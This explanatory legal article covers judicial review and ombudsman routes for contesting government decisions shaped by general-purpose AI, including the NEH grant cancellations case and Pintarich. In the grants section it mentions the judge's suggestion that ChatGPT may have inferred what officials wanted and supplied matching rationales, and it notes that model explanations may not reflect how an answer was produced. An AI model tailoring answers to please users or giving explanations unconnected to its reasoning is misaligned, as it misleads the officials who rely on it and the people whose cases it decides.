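# Challenging government decisions made with general-purpose AI: judicial review and ombudsman complaints

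## Routes for challenging a government decision, and how officials use language models

Judicial review is a court's examination of whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether it reached the best result. An ombudsman is an independent official who investigates complaints of bad administration and can usually recommend a remedy but not order one. People use both to contest decisions about benefits, visas, taxes, grants and licences. Both developed when officials read the files and made the decisions themselves. Officials now do some of this work with general-purpose models, which are AI models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that perform many tasks on instruction and were not built for one particular decision. An AI-mediated decision is one that a model's output determined or materially shaped, even if an official signed it.

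Lawyers disagree about how well existing public law can deal with automated decisions. The Law Commission, which recommends changes to the law in England and Wales, wrote in its *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025) that no specific legal framework there governs automated decisions by the state. It argued that public law developed to hold human officials to account, and that judicial review is "not well-suited" to scrutinising automated decisions. Sales (2025) was more hopeful in *AI and Public Law*, a lecture he gave as a justice of the UK Supreme Court. He found some ready-made tools in existing judicial review, though he expected courts to have to adapt them. Both were discussing automation in general, and much depends on which route a person takes and what kind of system the official used.

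### Review, appeal, court and ombudsman

Most people who challenge a decision start with internal review, which means asking the body that made it to look again. Normally a different official reconsiders both the facts and the law, and can replace the decision. According to the Law Commission, these reviews settle many more social security, immigration and tax claims than courts and tribunals do. The law sometimes requires a review before an appeal. In some areas, people who go on to appeal often win, which suggests that reviews miss some errors, although people who persist probably have stronger cases. Review is also a weak check on a faulty model if the second official runs the same file through the same model.

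A merits appeal goes to a tribunal that can remake the decision. It exists only where a statute creates one, usually for the person affected. UK benefits claimants, for instance, can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal. Because the tribunal finds the facts afresh, the appellant may never need to know what a model did. If the question is whether a claimant can walk fifty metres, the tribunal hears evidence about her walking, and a model's bad summary of her medical file no longer matters. Many decisions carry no such appeal, and for those the courts are the main legal check.

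To bring a judicial review in England and Wales, a claimant needs a "sufficient interest" in the matter and the court's permission. According to *The Administrative Court Judicial Review Guide 2025* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025), people whose legal rights a decision directly harms generally have a sufficient interest, and an association with real expertise may have one when it sues in the public interest. Judges treat judicial review as a last resort and generally refuse permission to anyone who has, or had, an adequate appeal or complaints procedure. Unless there is an exceptional public interest, they must also refuse permission if the result would very probably have been much the same without the fault. Claimants must start promptly and in any event within three months of the decision, even if they learned of it later. A person who discovers late that a language model drafted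 her refusal may therefore have little time left.

A claimant who wins usually gets a quashing order, which sets the decision aside, and the court then generally sends the matter back to the body that made it to decide again. The court can substitute its own decision only if a court or tribunal made the original one, the error was an error of law, and only one outcome was possible without the error. A claimant who wins against a government department can therefore receive the same refusal again, provided the department makes it lawfully. The court can also compel or forbid an action, or declare what the law is.

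A member of the public can also complain about a department to an ombudsman through a Member of Parliament, as described in *CHG1205*, a page of the UK tax authority's guidance on complaints. The ombudsman considers whether maladministration by the department led to an injustice that has not been put right. Maladministration means administrative fault, such as delay, poor records, wrong advice or unfair handling, whether or not it is unlawful. A department that kept no record of what its staff typed into a model could therefore be at fault even if a court found no legal error. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO) covers benefits, immigration and tax across the UK. PHSO's *How we can help MPs and your constituents* (2023) explains that the complaint should generally reach the MP within a year of the person becoming aware of the problem. The ombudsman's recommendations are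 not binding, but Cabinet Office guidance tells departments to seek an agreed outcome. In rare cases, where an injustice is not remedied, the ombudsman may make a special report to both Houses of Parliament.

The routes share some weaknesses. In *Challenges in Reviewing Automated Decision-Making in UK Administrative Justice*, Alshehri (2025) analysed documents from the UK's review institutions and grouped their difficulties with automated decisions into three categories: a lack of transparency, gaps in regulation and a shortage of expertise within the institutions.

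### The grounds of review in common-law courts

English courts group their reasons for setting a decision aside under three headings, which Sales summarises. Illegality means the public body exceeded its legal powers. Procedural unfairness, or procedural impropriety, means the body followed a flawed process, for example by not hearing from the person affected. Irrationality means the decision fell outside the range of reasonable responses open to the decision-maker. In some cases, notably human rights cases, the court also asks whether the decision was proportionate.

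In practice, many challenges rely on narrower rules. An official must weigh the considerations that the law makes relevant and ignore those it makes irrelevant. She must use a power for its proper purpose and must not hand the decision to someone else. She must not apply a policy so rigidly that she never considers the individual case, a fault that lawyers call fettering of discretion. She must also take reasonable steps to obtain the information she needs, a duty of inquiry known in English law as the *Tameside* duty.

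All of these rules concern how the official decided. If a model misreads a figure on a bank statement and an official refuses a visa because of the error, a tribunal hearing a merits appeal would look at the statement. A court on judicial review would ask whether the official took reasonable steps to check the figure, so it would need to know what she did with the model's output.

Other common-law countries use related tests. Under the US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, federal courts set aside agency action that is arbitrary, capricious or contrary to law. They judge the action on the administrative record, which is all the material the agency considered directly or indirectly. Canadian courts ordinarily ask whether a decision was reasonable and start from the reasons the decision-maker gave. In Australia, judges correct legal errors, while the Administrative Review Tribunal can remake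 many federal decisions on their merits.

### Administrative courts in civil-law countries

In France, Germany and Italy, a separate set of courts, with judges who specialise in public law, hears most disputes with the state. Germany's *Code of Administrative Court Procedure* assigns these disputes to independent courts separate from the administrative authorities. According to ACA-Europe, an association of Europe's highest administrative courts, the drafters of Germany's post-war constitution, the Basic Law, responded to the Nazi regime by guaranteeing access to the courts to anyone whose rights a public authority violates. In France, the Council of State is the highest administrative court. It checks whether lower courts applied the law and followed procedure correctly and, according to ACA-Europe, also hears direct challenges to ministers' regulations.

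Legislatures in these countries have also codified duties that English judges developed case by case. Section 24 of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act requires an authority to investigate the facts on its own initiative and to consider every circumstance relevant to the individual case. Section 39 requires written and electronic decisions to include a statement of reasons. Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires the Union's own administration to give reasons for its decisions. England has no general duty to give reasons, as Sales points out, although statutes and fairness often impose one. A German applicant who receives an unexplained refusal can therefore cite the code, while an English applicant may first have to argue that the authority had a duty to explain.

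The biggest difference for AI-mediated decisions is who collects the evidence. EUFJE's *Questionnaire 2019 Germany* (2019), a survey answer for a European forum of environmental judges, states that section 86(1) of the German code requires the court itself to establish the relevant facts, independently of what the parties submit. According to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, this is because the court seeks the substantive truth rather than a version both sides agree on. French procedure is also inquisitorial, and mostly conducted in writing. In judicial review, an English court ordinarily hears no oral evidence and orders no disclosure of documents. It relies on the duty of candour, which requires the public body to tell the court fully and frankly how it made its decision.

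So a German judge who suspects that a model shaped a refusal could ask for the instructions and the output even if the applicant has not requested them. This helps a claimant who does not know what software the authority uses, but it helps little if the authority kept neither the instructions nor the output.

Conticelli reports in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals* that Italian administrative courts regard algorithms as consistent with the constitutional principle of sound administration, because algorithms make public bodies more efficient.

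### Fixed rules, trained predictors and general-purpose models

Government has automated decisions for decades, and much of the legal writing concerns software quite unlike ChatGPT.

The oldest kind consists of fixed rules in code. A programmer turns the criteria into instructions, such as to refuse an application if turnover fell by less than a certain percentage. The same input produces the same output, as the Law Commission explains in *AI and the Law* (2025), which makes the system predictable. It can still treat people badly. Conticelli discusses a hypothetical case, modelled on real events in the Netherlands, in which a restaurant owner applies for pandemic aid online. The platform displays a page saying that she does not qualify, without giving reasons, and she cannot correct or resubmit the form. Her procedural complaint is strong, and a court could establish why she was refused,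 because an engineer with the code could find the rule that she failed.

Nobody writes the rule for a model trained to make one prediction. Developers supply past cases and their outcomes, and a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its scores match those outcomes well. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions has used an algorithm to pick out which claims for universal credit, the main working-age benefit, to investigate. Sales cites it as an example of opacity because learning algorithms find their own patterns, and their results do not show how much each variable counted. Even so, the developers decided in advance what question the model would answer. They can test such a model on thousands of old cases before anyone relies on it, and a given claim will normally get the same score until they retrain it.

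Developers train a general-purpose model on enormous quantities of text to predict missing words, then train it further on sample answers and human ratings so that it responds usefully to requests. The Law Commission describes how a small number of organisations make the largest models, while many others adapt them or build them into their own products. The model has no decision built into it, so the official supplies the task when she uses it. Her instructions and whatever the model learned in training together serve as the rule for deciding, and no public body approved that combination beforehand.

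Some existing legal commentary on automated systems applies less well to general-purpose models. Sales worries that automated systems apply rigid criteria and a single statistical model to every case, and he counts consistency among their likely benefits. Both points fit coded rules and trained predictors well. A general-purpose model can adapt to the details of a case in a way that fixed rules cannot, so the worry about rigidity is weaker. But it can also treat two identical files differently, which weakens the expected benefit of consistency.

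### Why the same file can produce different answers

A prompt is the written instruction and material that a person gives to a model, and the model's output depends on all of it. An official handling a building permit application will get very different documents from the same file if she writes "Does this application meet the conditions?" or "Draft a refusal of this application". Leaving out an attachment or changing the order of the papers may also change the result. In effect, the official writes part of the decision rule with each prompt, and a colleague may write a different one.

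The output can also vary when the prompt stays the same. A model produces text in small pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each one it assigns a score to every candidate, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and then draws one candidate at random. If candidate *i* has the score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*),

where the sum runs over all the candidates and *T* is a setting called the temperature. Suppose that only two words are in play, "grant" with a score of 2 and "refuse" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1 the model writes "grant" about 73 per cent of the time. Halving the temperature raises that to 88 per cent, and doubling it lowers it to 62. Close to zero the top-scoring word nearly always wins, although differences in how the supplier's computers group and round their calculations can still tip a near-tie.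 Many office products neither show the user this setting nor let her change it. Clear cases will mostly come out the same way regardless. The variation, which researchers have measured, does most damage in close cases, and those are the ones in which people have most reason to sue.

The company that supplies a model can replace it without changing the product name, so a prompt that a caseworker used in March may give a different answer in September. If the supplier has withdrawn the older version, nobody can repeat the original run. Some suppliers let customers fix a particular version, which postpones the problem until that version is withdrawn. Most models do not learn from one user's session to the next, so a department's own cases do not gradually change the model it uses.

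The last property is that a model's explanation of its recommendation may not describe the computation that produced it, even if the explanation is fluent, cites the right provisions and fits the recommendation. When asked why it recommended refusal, a model generates its answer as it generates any other text, as a likely continuation of the text so far. Government software could, for example, use a separate component to decide whether to grant or refuse, then instruct a language model that had no part in the decision to write the reasons for it. When a single model produces both the recommendation and the reasons, the explanation may sometimes be accurate, but a reader cannot tell from the wording. The developers cannot easily check either, because even experts struggle to establish why machine-learning models produce the outputs they do, a difficulty that the Law Commission calls opacity.

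Better models reduce these problems but do not remove them. If an official's model gives the right answer 19 times out of 20, then in the case it gets wrong she still has to show how she reached the decision to refuse.

### Summarising, classifying, drafting and deciding

ChatGPT and its rivals made AI far more accessible and set off what Sales (2025), in another speech that year, called a "storm of interest". Officials use these models in several ways, some of which leave more of the decision to the official than others.

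Summarising a long file can affect the outcome of a case, even though it looks like the most modest use of a model and the official still makes the decision. An official who reads only the summary decides on the facts that the model kept, so leaving out a sentence about an applicant's injuries can settle her case as firmly as an open recommendation to refuse. Summaries are attractive where files are huge. Sales quotes a ministerial estimate that a typical housing development application in England generates 4,000 pages of documents and takes up to 18 months. The UK Home Office has a tool that summarises asylum interviews, and Open Rights Group noted in its *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) that the asylum backlog makes faster methods "administratively essential".

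Officials can use a model to classify cases, for example as urgent or routine, or as inside or outside a policy. American officials used ChatGPT this way on humanities grants before cancelling them. The output may be a single word, and officials can run one prompt over hundreds of files in an afternoon, so a badly worded prompt affects every case in the batch.

Recommending and drafting go further, because the official starts from a finished answer. In a permit office, for example, software might pass an applicant's electronic documents to a model, which drafts a complete decision with reasons. An official then checks the draft and issues it, edits it or writes her own. The UK's Ministry of Justice uses Copilot, Microsoft's general-purpose assistant, for office work that includes drafting. According to the Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), the Lord Chancellor described the ministry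 in February 2026 as one of the fastest-growing users of Copilot in government, and judges in England and Wales also have access to it. The growth in use does not show how many drafts become decisions about individuals.

The blog Administrative Law Matters reports that a superior court quashed an arbitrator's decision. The scholarly articles and judgments he cited did not exist, and he had relied on no others. The judge accepted that decision-makers may get drafting help from clerks and colleagues if they make the decision themselves, and that a decision might survive if the AI's errors were peripheral. The same reasoning would suit an official who signs a model's draft, although an arbitrator is not a government department.

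A model decides alone when its use is what PHSO's *AI ethics & transparency policy* (2026) calls "solely automated", meaning that there is no meaningful human involvement. The policy adds that a human must actively review the outcome and be able to change it. Governments do let software decide alone, as in the Dutch events behind the restaurant owner's case, but that software followed fixed rules. Documented examples of a department leaving the whole decision to a general-purpose model are much harder to find. Conticelli reports that legislation in Catalonia and Andalusia allows full automation only where the official has no discretion, and that Estonia, for all its digital services, does not let machines exercise discretionary powers.

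An official who uses a language model to draft decisions can easily end up letting it make them without anyone intending this. If she approves two hundred drafts a day without reading any, those decisions are solely automated by PHSO's definition, even though her signature is on every letter.

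## The cancelled humanities grants: a court reviews decisions made with ChatGPT

In early April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants to scholars, writers, museums and archives, worth over $100 million. The grants came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that Congress created in 1965. Two officials from outside the agency had drawn up the list of cancellations, partly by asking ChatGPT about individual projects. On 7 May 2026 Colleen McMahon, a federal trial judge in New York, ruled the cancellations unlawful in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. Her opinion quotes the prompt, many of the outputs and the officials' emails, so readers can follow the decisions almost step by step.

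### How the officials chose the grants

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end funding connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology", as far as the law allowed. NEH staff rated each award made since President Biden took office as high, medium, low or not applicable for its connection with these subjects, but cancelled none. On 12 March Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body the president had set up within his executive office. Neither man had worked in government or managed grants before. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay", and had sorted grants under headings that included "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

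Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those that the NEH's staff had rated not applicable. For each one, he gave ChatGPT the short description from the agency's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He also told it to respond factually in under 120 characters, beginning with "Yes." or "No." and adding a brief explanation. He did not define DEI, and the government admitted that he was unsure what ChatGPT took the term to mean. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications or the NEH's own reviews of them.

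A 120-character answer has room for about twenty words. The question was also very broad, since most work in the humanities has something to do with culture, identity or history. One grant would have helped restore a Dutch colonial-era house in Albany, New York. ChatGPT's output linked it to DEI because the work would preserve and celebrate Dutch colonial architecture and culture. ChatGPT also answered "Yes" for a study of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, with an explanation that restated the project and ended in "#DEI".

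ChatGPT returned different answers for two grants involving veterans. It returned "Yes" for a grant to fund discussions about the experiences of Chinese American veterans, with the explanation that the project would recognise their contributions. It returned "No" for a grant to bring veterans and West Texas residents together to read about war, on the grounds that the project focused on veterans. McMahon found that the two projects differed in the ethnicity of the veterans, and that neither waste nor merit explained why only one was marked for cancellation.

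Fox copied the answers into his spreadsheets under the heading "DEI Rationale", combined them with the staff ratings and sent the lists to Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman. The judge counted 1,057 grants that DOGE had marked as DEI and cancelled for that reason. She found that DOGE had targeted the other cancelled grants, which it had not marked as DEI, because they dated from the Biden administration. Only about 40 Biden-era grants survived, mostly for archival projects such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson.

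Nobody told McDonald that ChatGPT had written the explanations, but he noticed that some of them made no sense. On 1 April he emailed Fox to say that a grant should continue where the rationale made clear it had no DEI component. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. McDonald later testified that he did not think AI was suitable for choosing which grants to end.

### How the use of ChatGPT came to light

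The recipients could not have learned any of this from their cancellation letters. One version, dated 1 April, said that the grant no longer served the agency's needs and priorities, and that the NEH was redirecting its money "in furtherance of the President's agenda". It did not mention DEI or ChatGPT.

Three scholarly associations, led by the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), sued in May 2025, as did a second group made up of the Authors Guild and several individual grant holders. In July the judge suspended the cancellations, before she had seen any detailed evidence about ChatGPT or DOGE's role. She thought the plaintiffs were likely to succeed on free speech but had not shown the same for their argument that DOGE had exceeded its powers. They eventually won on that argument too, with evidence they obtained only after a dispute about the administrative record.

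The government first produced 27 documents as the full record of more than 1,400 cancellations. All of them came from the NEH, though DOGE had prepared the final lists. None identified the criteria for choosing grants or the people who applied them, and none mentioned keyword searches or AI. On 18 December 2025 McMahon ruled that no court could meaningfully review the decisions on this record, and she ordered the government to add what the decision-makers had considered. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, an online case file, her order covered papers from DOGE and from the agency that formally employed Fox and Cavanaugh, as well as a shared spreadsheet that officials from several bodies had edited during the review. The Clearinghouse's file on the companion case, *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*,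 records the plaintiffs' allegation that the government had refused to search DOGE's records at all.

About 3,700 documents followed in January 2026. The government withheld 96 more as legally privileged, and in February the judge ordered it to hand those over as well. The method became clear only after the plaintiffs' lawyers had also questioned Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald under oath. McMahon concluded that the government had not searched for documents in good faith, and that the court had received false assurances that the first set was complete.

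All three men had used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically, and some of their messages were permanently lost. The plaintiffs asked the judge to penalise the government for the loss. She refused because the plaintiffs had won without the messages and had not proved that anyone deleted them to keep them out of the case. The ChatGPT answers survived because Fox had pasted them into spreadsheets. If he had only read them in a chat window, the plaintiffs might never have known about them.

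### Why the outputs counted as the government's own

Two of the three grounds on which the plaintiffs won depended on why the government had cancelled the grants. Under the US Constitution's First Amendment, which protects free speech, a government that funds private expression may not withdraw the money because it dislikes the viewpoint. Under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, it needs a very strong justification for sorting people by race or religion, and a strong one for sorting them by sex. The government's lawyers therefore argued that if any classification was based on viewpoint, ChatGPT had made it rather than the officials, and that Fox had used the tool only to bring out context.

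McMahon compared this to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it". DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the test that each grant had to pass and adopted the answers wholesale. Fox copied the explanations word for word, and neither he nor the government could identify any grant he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT. McMahon held that when the government adopts AI-generated classifications in its official actions, they are "the Government's own for constitutional purposes".

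An important condition of that holding is that Fox adopted ChatGPT's answers. He called them an "intermediary step", which might have carried some weight if he had ever overruled one. An official who read the applications and sometimes rejected the model's answer could more plausibly say that its explanations were not her reasons, though she would still be responsible for the question she asked it.

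Fox also defended several of the answers under oath. One cancelled grant would have funded a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, a mass killing of Black Americans in the years after the Civil War. Fox agreed that the film was DEI because it focused on "a singular race". He gave a similar answer about a film on Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust. He testified that he had done nothing to make sure ChatGPT's interpretation of DEI would not discriminate by race.

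His testimony strengthens the judgment where ChatGPT's outputs alone are weak evidence. The explanation a model gives after answering "Yes" does not prove why it answered "Yes". McMahon nevertheless treated the explanations as ChatGPT's actual reasons, finding hundreds of cases in which it had classified a grant solely because the grant involved a particular race, sex or other protected trait. Elsewhere she suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred what DOGE wanted and supplied rationales to match. But the legal question was why the officials had cancelled the grants, and they had adopted ChatGPT's explanations and, when asked about particular grants, agreed with them. The government also conceded that it had ended grants because of their perceived relation to DEI.

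### Officials without the power to decide

The third ground was that the people who made the decisions acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond their legal powers. Congress gave the power to award NEH grants to the agency's chairperson, who must take advice from a council of private citizens. The statute also provides for consequences if the chairperson finds that a recipient has substantially failed to meet a grant's purposes. A separate regulation lets an agency end a grant that no longer fits its priorities, but only "to the extent authorized by law". No statute gave DOGE any power over these grants. The president's orders gave it an advisory role, and the government had told the Supreme Court in another case that DOGE's authority was purely advisory.

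So McMahon had to establish whether DOGE had advised McDonald or decided for him. McDonald testified that he "was the final decider". But in his email of 1 April he had told Fox that "it's your decision", and Fox and Cavanaugh had then overruled him. Fox sent the letters from an address outside the NEH, with McDonald's typed signature, which McDonald had not added himself. McDonald could not explain why some grants survived and others did not. McMahon called his name on the letters "a fig leaf" and held that his later testimony could not outweigh the documents.

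This part of the ruling depended little on ChatGPT. DOGE's staff would have lacked the power to cancel the grants even if they had read every application themselves, and the ruling would not directly help someone whose grant the chairman had ended after consulting ChatGPT on his own. But the judge's way of identifying the real decision-maker could be useful in other cases. She asked who had chosen the grants to cancel, who could overrule whom, and whether the man whose name was on the letters could explain the results. An official who signs a model's drafts without reading them would have trouble explaining the results.

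US courts also allow this kind of claim only if the claimant shows that the official plainly exceeded the powers Congress gave and that there is no other adequate route to review. The plaintiffs met the second condition partly because DOGE may not count as an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act. Most government decisions made with AI come from bodies that clearly are agencies, so most claimants would have to use that Act.

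### The undecided claim of arbitrary action

The plaintiffs also brought a claim under the Act, arguing that cancelling grants en masse, without considering each one, was arbitrary and capricious. The judge did not decide this claim, which would have required her to say whether a one-line answer from ChatGPT, based on a short summary, is an adequate basis for ending a grant.

Her reason concerned which court could hear it. Under the Tucker Act, contract claims for money against the United States generally go to a specialist court, the Court of Federal Claims. In two emergency orders in 2025, the Supreme Court indicated that at least some challenges to cancelled grants under the Administrative Procedure Act belong there too. The Authors Guild group accepted that these orders appeared to rule out its claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, but kept the point open for an appeal. Because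 the plaintiffs had already won and would gain no further remedy, McMahon chose to wait for a full Supreme Court decision.

In July 2025 the judge thought a claim under the Act was likely to succeed, but only because the cancellations probably violated free speech. In her final opinion she scathingly criticised the method and at one point called the government's distinctions irrational, but that passage concerns equal protection. She was considering whether race, religion or sex had anything to do with merit or waste, and did not rule on whether ChatGPT was a reasonable way to sort grants.

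The dispute over the right court continues. *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants* (Guillén, 2026) reported in August that a federal appeals court had ruled against a different mass freeze but also said claimants could not force the agencies to pay the money. People who challenge a refused visa or licence should not face this obstacle, because they are not asking the government to honour anything like a contract. One of them may well be the first to get a ruling on whether this use of a language model is arbitrary.

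### Whether a neutral prompt and real checking would have survived

The cancellations would still have been unlawful if Fox had defined DEI carefully, given ChatGPT the full applications and checked every output himself. McMahon wrote that it did not matter whether DOGE had characterised a grant correctly, because the harm came from ending grants for their perceived viewpoint.

For their decisions to survive review, the officials would have needed to ask the model a different question. The chairman could have asked it to find recipients who had broken the terms of their grants, for example by failing to file financial reports. Staff could then have checked each file to confirm the breach, and the chairman could have decided what to do about it. Federal regulations allow an agency to end a grant for breach of its terms. The free speech and equal protection claims would probably have failed,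 unless the model or the staff had singled out particular groups, and nobody could have argued that the wrong person made the decision. The judge's order leaves room for this approach, since it allows the NEH to take future action on "lawful and individualized grounds".

It is harder to say whether such a process would also survive a claim of arbitrary action, because the opinion sets no minimum standard of checking. In *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, Ascher (2026), a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, argues that agencies should use language models only where accountable officials can meaningfully review and validate the work. Using a model to identify a missing financial report would easily meet this standard, because an official can look for the report. Fox's question would not meet it, because without a definition of DEI there was no right answer to check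 the output against.

It may be harder than this case suggests to tell whether an official really checked a model's answers. The judge relied on there being no evidence that Fox had ever disagreed with ChatGPT, which was damning given answers like the one about the Dutch house. But if a model is nearly always right, a conscientious official may check two hundred answers and overturn none. A court would learn more from a note of which documents she opened and what she found in them.

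The wording of the prompt also made the plaintiffs' case unusually easy to prove. Ascher observes that such direct evidence of a discriminatory motive is extremely rare in constitutional litigation. If Fox had asked ChatGPT which grants offered "poor value" and cancelled mostly the same projects, the plaintiffs would have had to infer his motive from the pattern of results.

### The order and the appeal

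McMahon declared the cancellations unlawful and ordered the government to withdraw the letters, notify every affected recipient and stop giving effect to the cancellations. Because she allowed the Authors Guild case to proceed as a class action, the order also protects recipients who never sued. She did not order immediate payment, since a claim to enforce payment might have to go to the Court of Federal Claims. By 30 June 2026 the NEH had begun to restore the grants, according to the Free Speech Center's encyclopedia entry *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

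The government appealed on 6 July 2026 to the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which covers New York. In late August the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing, with no decision on the appeal. The scholarly associations have a separate appeal in the same court about the closure of NEH offices and programmes. It was due for argument on 29 May, according to ACLS's *federal judge rules to restore national endowment of the arts funding* (2026).

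A trial judge's ruling does not bind other American courts, so for now they can choose whether to follow McMahon's ruling on AI outputs. The appeal may not change that, because the Second Circuit could uphold her order solely because DOGE had no power to cancel the grants, without addressing ChatGPT.

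## Legal power to automate, and whether an official really decided

A court reviewing a decision made with AI may first have to determine whether the law allowed anyone to make the decision that way, and who actually made it. In the grants case, outsiders with no power over the grants had chosen which ones to cancel. More often, the official has the power to decide, but it is unclear whether she used it or left the decision to the software.

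### Whether a power to decide includes a power to automate

When Parliament gives a particular person the power to make a decision, that person must normally make it. This rule against delegation stops people from shedding responsibility for powers that Parliament meant them to answer for. Ministers could never follow it literally, because statutes give some of them hundreds of thousands of decisions a year. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a case about the wartime requisition of a food factory, the English Court of Appeal therefore held that a civil servant's decision counts in law as the minister's own. The minister remains answerable to Parliament, including for leaving an important matter to someone too junior.

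Sales warned in his lecture to government lawyers that nobody can assume the *Carltona* principle covers an automated system, or that a statutory power to delegate to another person allows "delegation" to software. The *Carltona* principle depends on the official's place in a department, where the minister can choose her for her experience, instruct her and discipline her, and a language model holds no such post. Legislators have often not considered automation, even in fairly recent Acts, so a statute's wording may give a court little help.

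A public body's best reply is that software is a tool, like a calculator, and that using it does not delegate the decision. This argument works well for fixed rules in code. If a minister approves a rule that every applicant over 66 qualifies, she has arguably decided all those cases in advance and the computer only applies her decision. The argument works much less well when a general-purpose model is instructed to "assess whether this applicant is eligible", because it is hard to identify anything the minister or her officials decided beforehand.

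Sales thought that legal power to automate may not be a significant problem where a person actively decides and uses AI as an aid. He thought it was a real question where the system decides alone, or where a person supervises it without taking part in individual cases.

Parliament can remove the doubt by legislating, as it did long ago in some areas. Section 2 of the UK's Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make many benefits decisions, provided that an officer is responsible for its operation. The drafters had fixed rules in mind, but the wording is not limited to them. A claimant refused by a language model could plausibly argue that no officer is responsible for the model's operation if it runs on a supplier's computers and the supplier can change it at will. The department would answer, also plausibly, that its officer chose the model, wrote the prompt and could switch it off.

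### *Pintarich* and the letter that nobody read

The leading case on whether a computer-generated letter is a decision is the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about $1.16 million, of which about $335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. The request went to an official, Mr Celantano, who discussed it with both men by telephone.

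On 8 December the office sent Pintarich a letter agreeing to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015. According to the letter, this sum was "inclusive of" estimated interest, and it was only slightly more than the tax itself. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The office later told him the letter had been a mistake, and in May 2016 it cancelled only a small part of the interest.

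Celantano had typed some details into a template for bulk letters, and a computer had produced and sent the letter before he read it. He could not explain how the sentence about interest got into it. He had meant only to give Pintarich time to pay the tax while the office considered the interest. He also believed, wrongly, that he had no authority to cancel that much interest.

Pintarich argued that the office had used its power to cancel the interest in December 2014 and could not use it again less generously. All three appeal judges agreed that the letter, read naturally, meant the lump sum would settle everything, but he lost two to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision generally requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process, and then an outward act that makes the conclusion final. The letter was an outward act, but nobody had reached a conclusion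 about the interest. They accepted that the result might seem unfair, and thought the situation was "unlikely to arise very often".

Justice Kerr disagreed. He would have asked whether the official was doing his normal work and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision, and he thought the letter met both tests. He thought people could not rely on what government told them if an authority could disown a letter because its official had meant something else. He also noted that automated systems already made decisions in bulk without any human thought, and that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static". According to LegalWise Seminars' *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*, Pintarich then tried and failed to take the case to Australia's highest court.

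Suppose an official approves a repair grant of $5,000 and asks a language model to write the letter. The model writes $15,000, and she sends the letter without reading it. On the majority's view, she never concluded that the applicant should have $15,000, so there is no decision to pay it. On Kerr's view, the letter is a decision, and the authority must find a lawful way to correct it or have it set aside.

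The majority's view can help an applicant who has been refused. If the official sent out a model's refusal without considering the application, then the official reached no conclusion, and the applicant can argue that the authority still has to decide. On Kerr's view, the refusal would be a decision, but the applicant could challenge it for other faults. The majority's view should not usually prevent the applicant from appealing to a tribunal, because the judges distinguished earlier cases in which an implicit "decision" could be appealed.

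Even the majority's test is easy to meet. An official who reads a model's two-line recommendation and agrees with it has reached a conclusion, however carelessly. Decisions mainly fail the test when nobody thought about the question at all.

The majority's prediction that such cases would be rare is no longer convincing. Someone wrote the sentences in a template and can correct them, whereas a general-purpose model generates each letter afresh and may add a concession that appears in no other letter. The majority said that an authority would usually need evidence that its letter did not reflect a real conclusion, but the authority holds nearly all of that evidence. Kerr's approach protects the recipient better, although an authority could be bound, at least for a time, by a sentence that no human chose.

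### Australian legislation on automated decisions

Australia has no general statute on automated government decisions. Parliament authorises automation one scheme at a time, usually by providing that a computer's decision counts as a senior official's decision. Such a clause avoids the problem the majority identified in *Pintarich*, because the law treats the official as having made the decision whether or not anyone thought about the case.

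The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal legislation, told departments in its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) that a system needs express legislative authority if it makes an administrative decision under an Act. Departments must also name someone with ultimate responsibility, such as a minister or chief executive. The note also counts summaries and recommendations as automated decision-making, but does not require express authority for them.

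The most ambitious recent example is in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. The *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* (2026) became law in August 2026, and the Federal Register of Legislation lists it as in force. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), published while the bill was before parliament, the chief executive of the agency that runs the scheme may arrange for computer programs to take specified actions, including those that involve exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming "a state of mind". The results count as her own actions, and she can replace any that she considers wrong.

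For decisions that involve judgement, she must first publish an instrument setting out a decision tree, which lists circumstances that a program can identify objectively and gives the outcome for each. In the memorandum's example, the program could approve a claim for cheap, routine equipment if the item costs less than a set amount, appears on an approved list and fits the person's existing plan. Any case outside the listed circumstances goes to a human.

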